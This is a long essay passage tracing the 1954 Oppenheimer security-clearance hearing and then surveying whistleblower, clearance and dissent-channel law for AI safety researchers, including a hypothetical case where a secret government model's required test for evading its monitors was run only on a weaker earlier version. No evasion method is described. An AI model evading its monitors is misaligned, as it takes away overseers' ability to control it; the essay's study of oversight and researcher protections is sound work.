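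Nichols signed the final letter, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer*, on December 23. Most of its 24 charges concerned Communist friends, donations and meetings before 1943. The last charge cited reports that Oppenheimer had kept opposing the hydrogen bomb after Truman's decision, persuaded other scientists not to work on it, and sent the committee's two opinions to senior people at Los Alamos to turn them against the project.

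### Secret files and tapped telephones

A three-man Personnel Security Board heard the case in Washington from April 12 to May 6, 1954. Gordon Gray, a university president, chaired the board, and the other members were Thomas Morgan, a businessman, and Ward Evans, a chemist. Gray called the hearing an inquiry and not a trial. In practice, Oppenheimer had to persuade the board that he was not a risk, without the protections a court defendant would have had.

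The board spent the week before the hearing reading FBI files with Roger Robb, the lawyer who would present the case against Oppenheimer. The files ran to about 3,000 pages, and Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, could not see or answer them. When Garrison asked the Commission for other documents, Nichols refused because they were secret. Robb then had some of those documents declassified during the hearing so that he could surprise witnesses with them, which could easily make a witness who had forgotten a years-old letter look like a liar.

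Garrison, Oppenheimer's lead lawyer, was partly responsible for his own lack of clearance. In January the Commission offered to speed up a clearance for him, but he declined because it would not do the same for two of his colleagues. He changed his mind and asked for clearance on March 26, seventeen days before the hearing. Nichols, the Commission's general manager, later told him there had not been enough time, though Robb, the Commission's lawyer, had received his own clearance in eight days. Without clearance, Oppenheimer's lawyers had to leave the room four times while he stayed.

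The FBI also listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. It tapped his telephones and followed him from January 1, and sent its reports to Strauss, who passed them to Robb. The online *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* cites a count of at least 273 wiretap reports in the first half of 1954. The agent in charge in Newark questioned whether this was proper. His superiors replied that there was no criminal case and that Oppenheimer might flee the country. In April the agent reported that the tap had produced "absolutely no information of security interest", only information about the defense. Strauss asked the FBI to continue the tap.

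Strauss also chose the members of the board and later voted on the case himself. Most of his actions make sense as an attempt to win the case, but not as an attempt to find out whether Oppenheimer was dangerous.

### A clearance with one day left

Oppenheimer's consulting contract, and the clearance that went with it, ran out on June 30, 1954, so the government could have waited for them to expire. Rabi told the board that if officials did not want to consult Oppenheimer, they could simply not consult him. According to Time's *A Matter of Character*, Gray and Morgan, the board's majority, wrote that good sense would suggest not using him, but that the rules required them to give a definite answer.

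Eugene Zuckert, one of the commissioners, gave the best reason for not waiting for Oppenheimer's contract to lapse. In Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he explains that Los Alamos was still sending Oppenheimer detailed reports on its weapons, and that other scientists relied on his advice and needed to know whether they could keep talking to him. Letting the contract lapse would only have postponed that question.

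This was a reasonable argument for a ruling, but it does not explain the offers made before the hearing. In March Strauss told Garrison that he would try to have the charges withdrawn and the clearance temporarily restored if Oppenheimer resigned. That would have been a strange bargain if Strauss had mainly feared a leak, because Oppenheimer would still have known the same secrets after resigning. Eisenhower saw the same difficulty and wrote in his diary that acting now would be like "trying to find a door for a burned-down stable".

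The Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance one day before it was due to expire. It did him greater harm by publishing the hearing transcript. Gray had promised witnesses more than thirty times that their testimony would stay confidential, but on June 15 the Commission released all 992 pages. Harold Green, the Commission lawyer who drafted the charges, later said that a hidden microphone picked up Oppenheimer's lawyers worrying about how badly publication would hurt him. Green thought Strauss published the transcript to keep wavering commissioners in line.

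### Groves, Teller and Bush

Forty witnesses testified, and 28 of them firmly supported Oppenheimer (Jaeggli, 2022, *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*). Two of the most damaging witnesses had worked with him during the war.

General Groves defended his choice of Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos. But when Robb asked whether he would clear Oppenheimer in 1954, Groves said he would not if he were a commissioner applying the Atomic Energy Act. He read the law as barring anyone who could reasonably be thought a danger, even if the chance was only 5 or 10 percent, and regardless of their past work or usefulness. This test was much stricter than the one he had used in 1943, when he needed a director and knew about Oppenheimer's Communist friends.

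Groves may have had another motive. Polenberg reports that in 1943 Groves had promised Oppenheimer that he would keep the name of Oppenheimer's brother Frank out of an espionage inquiry. Jaeggli, citing a biography of Oppenheimer, writes that Strauss had threatened to accuse Groves of covering up Oppenheimer's lies.

Teller testified that Oppenheimer was loyal, but said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". On Oppenheimer's wisdom and judgment since 1945, Teller said "one would be wiser not to grant clearance." He was assessing Oppenheimer's advice, above all about the hydrogen bomb, and his answer didn't mention any risk that Oppenheimer would give away secrets. Many physicists shunned Teller afterward.

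Vannevar Bush, who had managed the wartime research, told the board that Oppenheimer was "being pilloried because he had strong opinions, and had the temerity to express them". Bush's objection carried particular weight because he was clearly not a radical.

### What Oppenheimer had done wrong

The strongest evidence against Oppenheimer concerned a conversation in early 1943, not the hydrogen bomb. His friend Haakon Chevalier, a professor of French, told him that an engineer named George Eltenton could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused at once to take part, but he did not report the conversation for months.

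In August Oppenheimer told an Army intelligence officer, Colonel Boris Pash, about Eltenton. He also said that an intermediary had approached three people on the project, but he would not name the intermediary. He identified Chevalier only in December, when Groves ordered him to. At the hearing he said the story of three approaches was a lie, and when Robb asked why he had told it, he answered, "Because I was an idiot."

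This was serious misconduct. Oppenheimer was running the most secret laboratory in the country, Soviet agents were trying to get into the project, and he admitted that his silence had held up the investigation. A junior employee who did the same would probably have lost his job. Nichols also fairly questioned the new version, asking why Oppenheimer would try to protect an innocent friend by inventing a story that made the friend look guiltier. Nichols suspected that the 1943 story was the true one. Polenberg suggests that Oppenheimer may have been shielding Frank, but it is unclear whether anyone approached Frank.

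Oppenheimer had also stayed in touch with Chevalier, and visited him in Paris in December 1953, when he believed he still held a clearance. Over the years, he gave officials different accounts of whether he had known that certain people were Communists. He was not always candid about the 1949 advice either, and told the board that his committee had opposed only a crash program. Time reported that when Robb read out the majority's sentence that the super should "never be produced", Oppenheimer conceded that it opposed the program itself.

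Oppenheimer also testified that the committee was "surprisingly unanimous" and that he did not know what Seaborg thought. Robb then produced a letter that Seaborg had sent Oppenheimer two weeks before the 1949 meeting, in which Seaborg wrote that he deplored the prospect of a great effort on the super but could not conclude that the country should not make it. Oppenheimer had left this out of his report to the Commission, although the government had good reason to want to know that one of its nine advisers leaned towards going ahead.

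### The board blamed his advice, and the Commission said it had not

On May 27 the board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. The majority, Gray and Morgan, found that he was loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets. They gave four reasons for voting against him: he had disregarded security rules, other people could influence him, he had been less than candid with the board, and his conduct on the hydrogen bomb was "disturbing".

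The board found little support for the charges about the hydrogen bomb. It found that Oppenheimer had not openly opposed the project after Truman's decision or urged scientists to stay away from it, and that he had sent the committee's opinions to Los Alamos because the Commission told him to. Gray and Morgan objected to his lack of enthusiasm. They believed the work would have started sooner with his "enthusiastic support", and that he should have told other scientists when he dropped his opposition. They insisted that nobody should be tried for his opinions, but it is hard to see how an adviser could sincerely oppose a weapon and also be enthusiastic about it.

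They also worried that he had used his influence in matters beyond technical judgment. This is a reasonable concern about scientific advisers in general, and Oppenheimer had once told Teller much the same about scientists and politics. But the Commission had asked his committee whether to start an all-out program, which physics alone couldn't answer.

Garrison asked how a scientist could risk advising the government if a board might later measure his enthusiasm. Nichols then dropped this part of the case. In his June 12 recommendation, he wrote that honest technical opinions had no bearing on security, and he used the hydrogen bomb only as evidence about Oppenheimer's truthfulness. Polenberg thinks that Nichols and Robb still blamed Oppenheimer for his advice but left it out for fear of alienating scientists.

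The Commission voted four to one against Oppenheimer on June 29. In the main opinion, Strauss, Zuckert and Joseph Campbell found "fundamental defects in his 'character'" and associations with Communists that went beyond what was prudent (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). Thomas Murray reached the same result separately and went further, calling Oppenheimer disloyal.

| Who | On the hydrogen bomb | On his conduct and associations | Restore clearance? |
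|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Morgan | Lack of enthusiasm hurt the country's security | Disregard for security rules, open to influence, not candid | No |
| Evans | He did not hinder it | The Commission knew about them when it cleared him in 1947 | Yes |
| Nichols | Relevant only to his truthfulness | Past Communist ties, the Chevalier lies, obstruction | No |
| Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell | He was entitled to his opinion | Defects of character, continuing associations | No |
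| Smyth | His record was "untarnished" | One inexcusable episode, eleven years old | Yes |

The three commissioners also wrote that the board had attached no importance to Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate. This was misleading at best, since the board had listed his conduct on the hydrogen bomb among its controlling reasons. The commissioners themselves counted the Seaborg letter against his character, so his part in the debate remained part of the case.

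The final ruling punished Oppenheimer for lies and friendships, and he had lied. But Groves had known about the Chevalier story since 1943 and the FBI since 1946, and the Commission already had most of the damaging information when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. The new information, such as the Seaborg letter and the recent visits to Chevalier, was minor compared with what the Commission had accepted before. The larger changes since 1947 were that the government had adopted a stricter clearance rule, McCarthy had become powerful, and Oppenheimer had given advice that Strauss and the Air Force hated.

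Opposing the crash program was not enough by itself to cost someone a clearance. Conant, Fermi and Rabi had signed the same report as Oppenheimer, and the government did not bring charges against them. Conant was the top American official in West Germany when he testified. *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954), an essay in *Partisan Review*, points out that people of very different politics shared Oppenheimer's reasons for opposing the program. He was unusual in having a thick security file and a determined enemy who ran the agency. His opponents went after him because of his advice and used his past as the grounds.

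### Evans and Smyth

Ward Evans had seemed the board member most hostile to Oppenheimer, so his dissent surprised Gray and Morgan. He wrote that the government had taken a chance on Oppenheimer in 1947 because it needed his talents, and was now investigating him again for practically the same things after he had done the job. Evans thought Oppenheimer was less of a risk in 1954 than in 1947. He predicted that refusing the clearance would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country". His first draft was so poor that Gray asked Robb, who had argued the case against Oppenheimer, to help rewrite it. Polenberg thinks this may explain why the dissent left some of the majority's main arguments unanswered.

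Henry Smyth, the only scientist among the commissioners, wrote a much stronger dissent. Smyth (1954) argued in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that the only question was whether Oppenheimer might reveal secrets, on purpose or by accident, and that a person's character and friends mattered only as evidence about that. After years of surveillance and repeated investigations, the record contained no sign that Oppenheimer had ever revealed a secret.

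Smyth called Oppenheimer's lies about the Chevalier incident inexcusable but found nothing like them in the eleven years since. He thought most of the other contradictions were failures of memory. He asked what Oppenheimer could have gained by hiding Seaborg's letter and then giving it to the Commission in his own files. Seaborg had also raised no objection when the committee reviewed its advice in December 1949.

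Smyth thought a clearance decision should weigh the danger of a leak against the good a person might do for the country, while Groves thought the law allowed only the danger to count. Smyth's approach is better suited to advisers, because the country loses their help when it refuses to listen to them. But it allows favoritism, since officials are more likely to forgive a famous physicist than an unknown technician.

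### Did later advisers keep quiet?

Scientists protested loudly at first. At Los Alamos, Fred Ribe, a junior physicist, wrote a petition on June 7, after the board made its recommendation but before the Commission voted. He collected 282 signatures in a day. The petition eventually had 494 signatures according to Jaeggli's article, or 492 according to a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (1954), which put this at more than half of the laboratory's scientific staff. Less than a third of Chicago's scientific staff had signed Szilard's petition in 1945. Ribe telegraphed his petition to Eisenhower and the Commission, and newspapers covered it.

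The signers warned that the decision would make it harder to recruit scientists for weapons laboratories. Strauss wrote back that the Commission did not want "yes men". He then visited Los Alamos, where angry scientists told him he had created a grave morale problem. The laboratory's branch of the Federation gave him a list of proposed changes to the clearance rules, including explicit protection for the right to dissent.

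Other groups protested too. The American Physical Society had drafted one statement in case Oppenheimer won and another in case he lost, according to Physics Today (2026). *Protest by U.S. Scientists* (1954), in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*, reported the Federation's complaint that the security system was "motivated more by the risks of politics than the risks of disclosure of information". But most newspapers approved of the verdict, according to the American Physical Society's *Oppenheimer's Security Clearance Revoked*.

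These protests, like several gloomy predictions, are good evidence that scientists were angry and worried, but not that they changed their advice. Lloyd Berkner, who headed the organization that ran Brookhaven National Laboratory, suggested that clearance rules might be teaching scientists to avoid any idea with a military use. The Federation of American Scientists' *A-E Bill Recommitted* (1954), which summarizes his article, also reports that a House subcommittee on military research had found clearance procedures important to relations with civilian scientists. The subcommittee's hearings were on a different subject, so witnesses evidently cared enough to bring up clearances. But Berkner was describing a risk and the subcommittee a grievance, and neither shows that scientists' advice changed.

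There is even less evidence that scientists left or refused to join. Neither Jaeggli nor the Federation's newsletter gives a number for resignations or failed recruitment at Los Alamos. The best-documented resignation is that of a lawyer, Green, who asked to leave the case in February 1954 when he saw how it was developing and quit the Commission after its decision. Ribe organized the petition and still rose to lead a division at Los Alamos.

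Historians have generally judged the case harshly. Polenberg calls it a classic illustration of McCarthyism and titles his conclusion "An Abuse of the Power of the State". *American Prometheus*, the biography that Jaeggli draws on, says the case put all scientists on notice that challenging state policies could have serious consequences. That fairly describes the warning scientists received, but it doesn't show how many of them heeded it.

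The hearing clearly did not silence every scientist. Rabi and Hans Bethe testified for Oppenheimer and went on advising the government. In 1958 Bethe led a study for Eisenhower's science advisers on how to monitor a nuclear test ban, a policy many weapons scientists opposed. But both men were famous and had other jobs to go back to. The hearing was most likely to silence younger people who depended on their clearances and had something awkward in their past. If one of them decided not to sign a critical report in 1955, there would usually be no record of it.

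The hearing silenced one adviser inside the government. Oppenheimer never held a clearance again and gradually withdrew from public life. He had been one of the few people with the knowledge and standing to argue against a weapon from the inside. The hearing probably also made some other advisers more careful, because they had watched a board hold a lack of enthusiasm against the country's best-known scientific adviser. Nobody has been able to show how many became more careful or what they would otherwise have said.

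### The 2022 order

On December 16, 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department succeeded the Commission, vacated its 1954 decision to revoke Oppenheimer's clearance. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (Granholm, 2022), she said that the decision came from "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations" and that more evidence of bias had since come to light.

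Granholm issued the order, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, because she found that the Commission had broken its own rules in ways that affected the fairness of the case. She did not reconsider whether he deserved a clearance. This was probably wise, since the witnesses were dead and a new ruling on the Chevalier story would have been guesswork. The order therefore did not settle whether a board may count an adviser's lack of enthusiasm against him.

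## What protects a cleared AI safety researcher who objects today?

In 1954 a security board held Oppenheimer's lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb against him. American law now forbids officials to take away a clearance as punishment for reporting lawbreaking, mismanagement or a specific danger, though courts rarely check whether officials have obeyed. The law doesn't protect people who simply think a lawful policy is wrong, so it probably wouldn't protect Szilard's petition. It would give some protection to a researcher who could show that someone had skipped a required safety test.

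### The rules for secret work

In 1998, Congress passed the *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act*, the first law for whistleblowers in the intelligence agencies. Someone with an "urgent concern" takes it to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress. The act excluded "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters" from its definition of an urgent concern. It created a way to complain but, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) notes, gave no specific protection to the people who used it.

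The act also left unclear who decides what is urgent. In 2019 an inspector general found that a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president was urgent and credible. Justice Department lawyers disagreed, and the acting Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, at first withheld the complaint from Congress. A 2022 law gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what is urgent, according to a Congressional Research Service report.

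The White House added protection against reprisal in 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information*. It forbids officials in any executive agency to act against someone's clearance because of a protected report. The agency's inspector general reviews complaints, and a dissatisfied employee can ask for a second review by three inspectors general from other agencies. The inspector general who would chair that panel decides whether it meets. If it does, it has 180 days to finish, and the agency head has another 90 to reply. Either review can only recommend a remedy. The directive creates no right enforceable in court, and a later president could withdraw it.

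Congress put a similar ban into law in 2014. The law, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, covers contractors' staff as well as government employees. It also applies to decisions about whether someone needs to know particular information, so an agency would seem to break it by cutting a critic out of one part of a project in reprisal, even if the critic kept their clearance.

The table compares the 1998 act and the clearance statute with two laws that forbid employers to fire or demote people for certain reports:

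| Law | Whom it covers | What they may report | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence whistleblower act, 1998 | Intelligence staff and contractors | Serious problems or lawbreaking in an intelligence activity; false statements to Congress | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees |
| Clearance statute, 2014 | Government and contractors' staff whose clearance or access is at stake | Lawbreaking, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors up to the agency head, an inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence; the intelligence committees for urgent concerns |
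| Energy Department law, 1999 | The department's defense staff and contractors | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, false statements to Congress | The inspector general, the FBI, members and cleared staff of oversight committees |
| Contractor law, 2013 | Staff of most federal contractors outside intelligence | Much the same as the clearance statute, but tied mainly to a contract or grant | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, some company managers |

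The Energy Department law matters because the department owns the nuclear weapons laboratories and could plausibly host a secret AI project. The U.S. Code's *Whistleblower protection program* lets the department's defense workers take classified evidence to Congress, but they must first get guidance from the inspector general on how to do so safely. The law does not include public danger among the things they may report.

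A separate law protects jobs in the intelligence agencies but has a different gap. According to *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections*, a collection of statutes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, a contractor may not punish a whistleblower even if an agency official asks it to. But the ban does not apply if the official gives an order that the contractor has no discretion to refuse.

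Congress has been working on a stronger law for other contractors. The Senate passed its bill unanimously (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *At Peters’ Urging, Senate Passes Peters & Grassley Bipartisan Legislation*). The House passed its own version, which leaves out intelligence contractors (FedManager, *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*). On November 30, 2026, the House debated the Senate's bill, which would also cover reprisals ordered by a federal employee, but postponed the vote (Bureaucracy Times, *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill*, 2026). That bill will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

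### Why courts stay out of clearance decisions

Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a Navy submarine facility in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then fired him because the job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying the clearance. The Court called such a decision "a sensitive and inherently discretionary judgment call", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's summary of a later case, *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction*.

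The Court reasonably concluded that judges are poorly placed to second-guess a clearance decision, which is a prediction about whether someone might give away secrets. This reasoning is less convincing when the dispute is about motive, because judges regularly decide whether an employer fired someone for a legitimate reason or in retaliation. They could ask the same question about a clearance decision without making the prediction themselves.

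Courts have mostly not drawn that distinction. In the case Jenner & Block describe, a former employee of a contractor sued the company, not the government, for retaliation. The appeals court still refused to hear the claim because it would have had to question the agency's motives.

Under *Egan*, Congress can authorize courts to review clearance decisions, but the clearance statute does not. Courts may still hear some constitutional claims, such as that an agency punished protected speech, though judges disagree about how far this extends to clearances.

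### The 1945 petition under today's rules

If these rules had been in force on July 19, 1945, when Szilard gave his petition to Compton, the clearance statute would have covered him because he worked for a university under a government contract. But the petition was probably not a protected disclosure, because it expressed a policy disagreement rather than reporting a crime, waste or mismanagement. It asked Truman to make a different choice about a weapon that he had the authority to use.

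Szilard's best argument would have been that the bomb was a danger to the public. It endangered the people of Hiroshima, and the statute does not limit "public health or safety" to Americans. But if this argument succeeded, almost any objection to a bombing raid would count as a protected disclosure, and it's hard to imagine an agency agreeing to that. The petition's warning about a future arms race was probably too general to count as a "specific" danger.

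Szilard could have done better by rewriting the petition as a report of lawbreaking. He would have needed only a reasonable belief that the plan broke the law, and the United States had ratified the 1907 Hague rules, which forbade bombarding undefended towns. But officials would have replied that Japan's cities were defended.

Under today's rules, Compton, Nichols, Groves and Stimson could all have received a protected report, as superiors or as officials responsible for the subject. The list of recipients stops at the head of the agency. Neither the statute nor Obama's directive names the President, to whom Szilard addressed his sealed envelope.

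No one would have had to pass the petition on, either. The clearance statute forbids officials to punish a report's author, but they can set the report aside. Groves could still have kept the papers for a week, and Stimson's assistant could have filed them.

Only the 1998 act sets deadlines for passing on a complaint. It covers intelligence activities, so a petition about dropping a bomb would fail even without the exclusion for policy differences. If an inspector general had accepted the petition on July 19, he would have had until August 2 to decide whether it was credible. Stimson would then have had until August 9, three days after Hiroshima, to send it to Congress. The act would not have required anyone to show it to Truman.

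If Groves had then pulled Szilard's clearance, the dispute could have lasted much longer:

1. Groves suspends the clearance for an investigation. Szilard cannot appeal for up to a year, or longer if the agency head certifies that a longer suspension is necessary to prevent imminent harm to national security.
2. The Army revokes the clearance. Szilard has 90 days to appeal within the agency.
3. An inspector general has 180 days to investigate, and can extend this.
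4. Szilard must show that the petition was a "contributing factor". The Army can still win by showing that it would probably have done the same without the petition, and the reviewer must give "the utmost deference" to its assessment of the security threat.
5. If he loses, he has 60 days to appeal to the Director of National Intelligence. The statute sets no deadline for the director's answer.

If each stage took all the time allowed, without extensions, the last appeal would be due after

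365 + 90 + 180 + 60 = 695 days,

or in June 1947. If Szilard won, the agency would have to restore his position as nearly as practicable, and could pay lost wages and up to $300,000 in damages. But Groves had years of complaints about him on file, including his disregard for compartmentalization, so the Army could easily have claimed another reason. And Szilard could win only if the petition was a protected disclosure to begin with.

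Even a successful complaint can harm the person who made it. ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, reports that a whistleblower named MacQueen won a clearance dispute with the Pentagon but suffered serious damage to his finances, family and career. Another Pentagon employee, Adam Lovinger, was still waiting to get his clearance back when the article appeared.

### A secret model with doubtful safety tests

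A hypothetical researcher works for an AI company on a secret government model. The project's regulations require testing whether the finished model can evade its monitors. She learns that the team tested only an earlier, weaker version, and that managers plan to start using the finished one in ten days.

She should describe exactly what happened. If she writes that the regulation requires a test of the finished model and that nobody has run one, she is reporting a violation. If she writes instead that the tests are inadequate, her managers can reply that they considered the risk and accepted it. If the requirement appears only in an informal guideline, she could still call the omission mismanagement, which the clearance statute has not required to be "gross" since 2022.

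She is in a much weaker position if no rule required the test. She would have to argue that the model posed a "substantial and specific danger". This could be hard to prove because experts disagree about the risks of powerful AI and when they might appear, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. In a 2024 open letter, employees of AI companies complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that those laws protect people who report violations, but the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal.

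Her options for reporting depend on who runs the project. In an intelligence agency she could file an urgent concern, but the 21 days allowed for it to reach Congress would end 11 days after the model went into use. In the Energy Department she might reach Congress faster, by getting the inspector general's guidance and then taking the classified evidence to a member of an oversight committee. To use that route she would have to report the broken rule or gross mismanagement, because danger alone does not qualify. These laws do not require anyone to delay the model while somebody checks her claim.

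If she lost her clearance, she would complain to the agency's inspector general, as the official guidance in *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances* advises, and follow the same steps as Szilard. Her case would be stronger than his because she had reported a specific violation, and a suspension soon afterward would look suspicious. But the agency would still get the "utmost deference" on security. Her company might say it fired her only because she could no longer do classified work, and a court that followed the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would not question that explanation.

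A cleared researcher could not safely take classified test results to a newspaper. Talking about unclassified matters may also become riskier. In September 2026 the Trump administration was considering a large expansion of nondisclosure agreements in federal agencies. Virginia Democrats responded by proposing a bill that would let federal whistleblowers sue if they were disciplined for violating such agreements (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*).

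### Staff who do not work on secrets

A safety researcher who works on a company's ordinary commercial models has better protection in some places, especially California. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating over certain reports by employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

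The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees can sue if they are punished. Once they show that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have punished them anyway. That is a far harder test than an agency faces over a clearance.

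SB 53 mainly protects safety staff, so an engineer with other duties who notices the same danger may have to rely on more general laws. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so a researcher might lose much of her protection if the government took over her company's work.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover all employees and independent contractors (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). It would protect reports of violations of federal law and of dangers to public safety, health or national security, and companies could not use confidentiality agreements to take these rights away. Workers who won their cases could get their jobs back with double back pay.

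Gitau and colleagues support the bill but criticize its wording, which protects a report of danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond". A company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, and the employee would have to prove both the danger and the failure. The bill also leaves out researchers at independent organizations that test a company's models, because they do not work for the company.

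Senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, and it was still in committee in July 2026 (PolicySoup, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). A House draft from June also has a section against retaliation (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Congress had enacted neither by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three other federal bills on advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would probably remain in force if they passed.

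The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up internal reporting channels. A company must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months, tell the worker what it is doing about it. Workers can also go straight to the authorities, and they may go public if the authorities do not act or the danger is imminent. If a company punishes a whistleblower, it must prove that it had another reason. From August 2, 2026, the directive also covers breaches of the EU's AI Act. But the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, and the directive leaves national secrecy laws in place, so the directive would be of little use inside a secret program.

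### Dissent channels at three agencies

Whistleblower laws mostly don't protect honest disagreement, but some agencies have dissent channels for it. These are formal procedures for raising an objection with senior officials, with a promise of no retaliation.

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to send messages disagreeing with foreign policy to the department's planning staff, who pass them to the Secretary of State and other senior officials. The department's rules have called for an acknowledgment within two working days and a substantive reply within 30 to 60 days. Franck's committee got much less than that, but officials still don't have to act on the dissent.

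Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, was one of the first diplomats to dissent this way. In April 1971 he and his staff condemned the US government's silence about Pakistan's killings of civilians in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon did not change his policy and had Blood transferred. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, also without success. About a thousand people signed a dissent against Trump's travel ban in 2017, and the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or leave.

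In July 2021, 23 diplomats at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government might soon collapse and asked for a faster evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read their message and replied. Officials said some of what the diplomats wanted was already under way, so it's hard to tell how much the warning changed. Kabul fell a month later. The State Department keeps most dissents private, so other successes may never have become public.

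The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants, has a more demanding process for technical disagreements. An employee files a "differing professional opinion", and a three-person panel examines it. Its members should know the subject and, ideally, come from outside the employee's chain of command. A senior manager then makes a decision, which the employee can appeal. The target for a decision is usually about four months.

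In the 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the Commission, objected to rules that let plants keep operating with cracked steam generator tubes. In 2001, about ten years after he first raised the problem, a panel of outside experts found merit in several of his points. The Commission did more research but kept the rules. Michael Peck, an inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in 2013 that the plant should shut down until its owner proved it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The Commission rejected his view and his appeal, and the plant kept running.

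The Energy Department has a similar process for technical concerns about the environment, safety and health, and contractors' staff can use it, but they have reason to be cautious. In 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, a senior engineer for a contractor at the department's Hanford site, told managers that the tanks in a planned nuclear waste plant might not mix their contents safely. He lost his post within days. The department later stopped work on parts of the plant to resolve problems like those he had described, and his former employer settled his lawsuit for $4.1 million in 2015. Tamosaitis had not used the formal process, but a promise from the department not to retaliate would have given him little protection if the company could still remove him.

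### Borrowing a channel for an AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse imagines a single AGI project under the US government and recommends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process as the main model for handling dissent. She prefers channels that try to resolve a disagreement over those that only report it to leaders, because the most important objections in an AGI project are likely to be technical. Contractors could use her proposed channel, members of the project's internal audit team could hear cases, and objectors could appeal. A surrogate could speak for someone who wanted to stay anonymous, which she thinks would help because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing channels.

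Hastings-Woodhouse also wants Congress to change the law. The Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, considers it "untested" whether statutory protections cover people who use a dissent channel. She suggests that Congress could write the channels into the law, and could also protect anyone who reasonably believes that a report would make a catastrophe less likely. Under the second change, the researcher with the doubtful tests would not have to prove a specific danger.

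These changes would help, but the surrogate is less useful than it sounds, because a manager can easily guess who complained if only five people know that a team tested the wrong model. The audit team would also need clearances, and officials who wanted the project to go faster might control who gets them. A dispute that lasted ten years, as Hopenfeld's did, would be far too slow for AI, and even a four-month review could end after the project had replaced the model in question.

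The Commission also has the advantage of regulating other people's reactors, so when it accepts an engineer's objection, a power company bears most of the cost. An AGI project would be judging an objection to its own work, and accepting it might mean falling behind a rival.

The broader legal protection would also cover many weak complaints, because almost any decision in an AGI project might affect the chance of a catastrophe. An employee who expected to be fired could file a report and then claim the firing was reprisal. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring some technical evidence, but it would have to accept some bad complaints to protect researchers who cannot yet prove a danger.

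A technical panel would suit the researcher who found that her colleagues had tested the wrong model. It would suit the Franck Report less well, because the report's main argument was about trust between governments, not how the bomb worked. An objector who thought the race itself was a mistake would need something more like the State Department's channel, with legal protection for disagreement about policy. None of the American whistleblower laws in the table provides that protection.

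## What has happened to AI staff who raised safety objections?

Most of the AI company staff whose objections became public had resigned or were about to. This record is skewed because a manager who accepts an objection rarely announces it, and an employee who loses the argument and stays has good reason to keep quiet. Objections probably fail less often than the known cases suggest, and those cases show almost nothing about how many people decided not to object.

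Surveys of researchers don't fill the gap, because they mostly measure opinions about the danger itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent. That suggests many people had grounds for an objection, but it doesn't show how many raised one with their employer.

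### OpenAI in 2024

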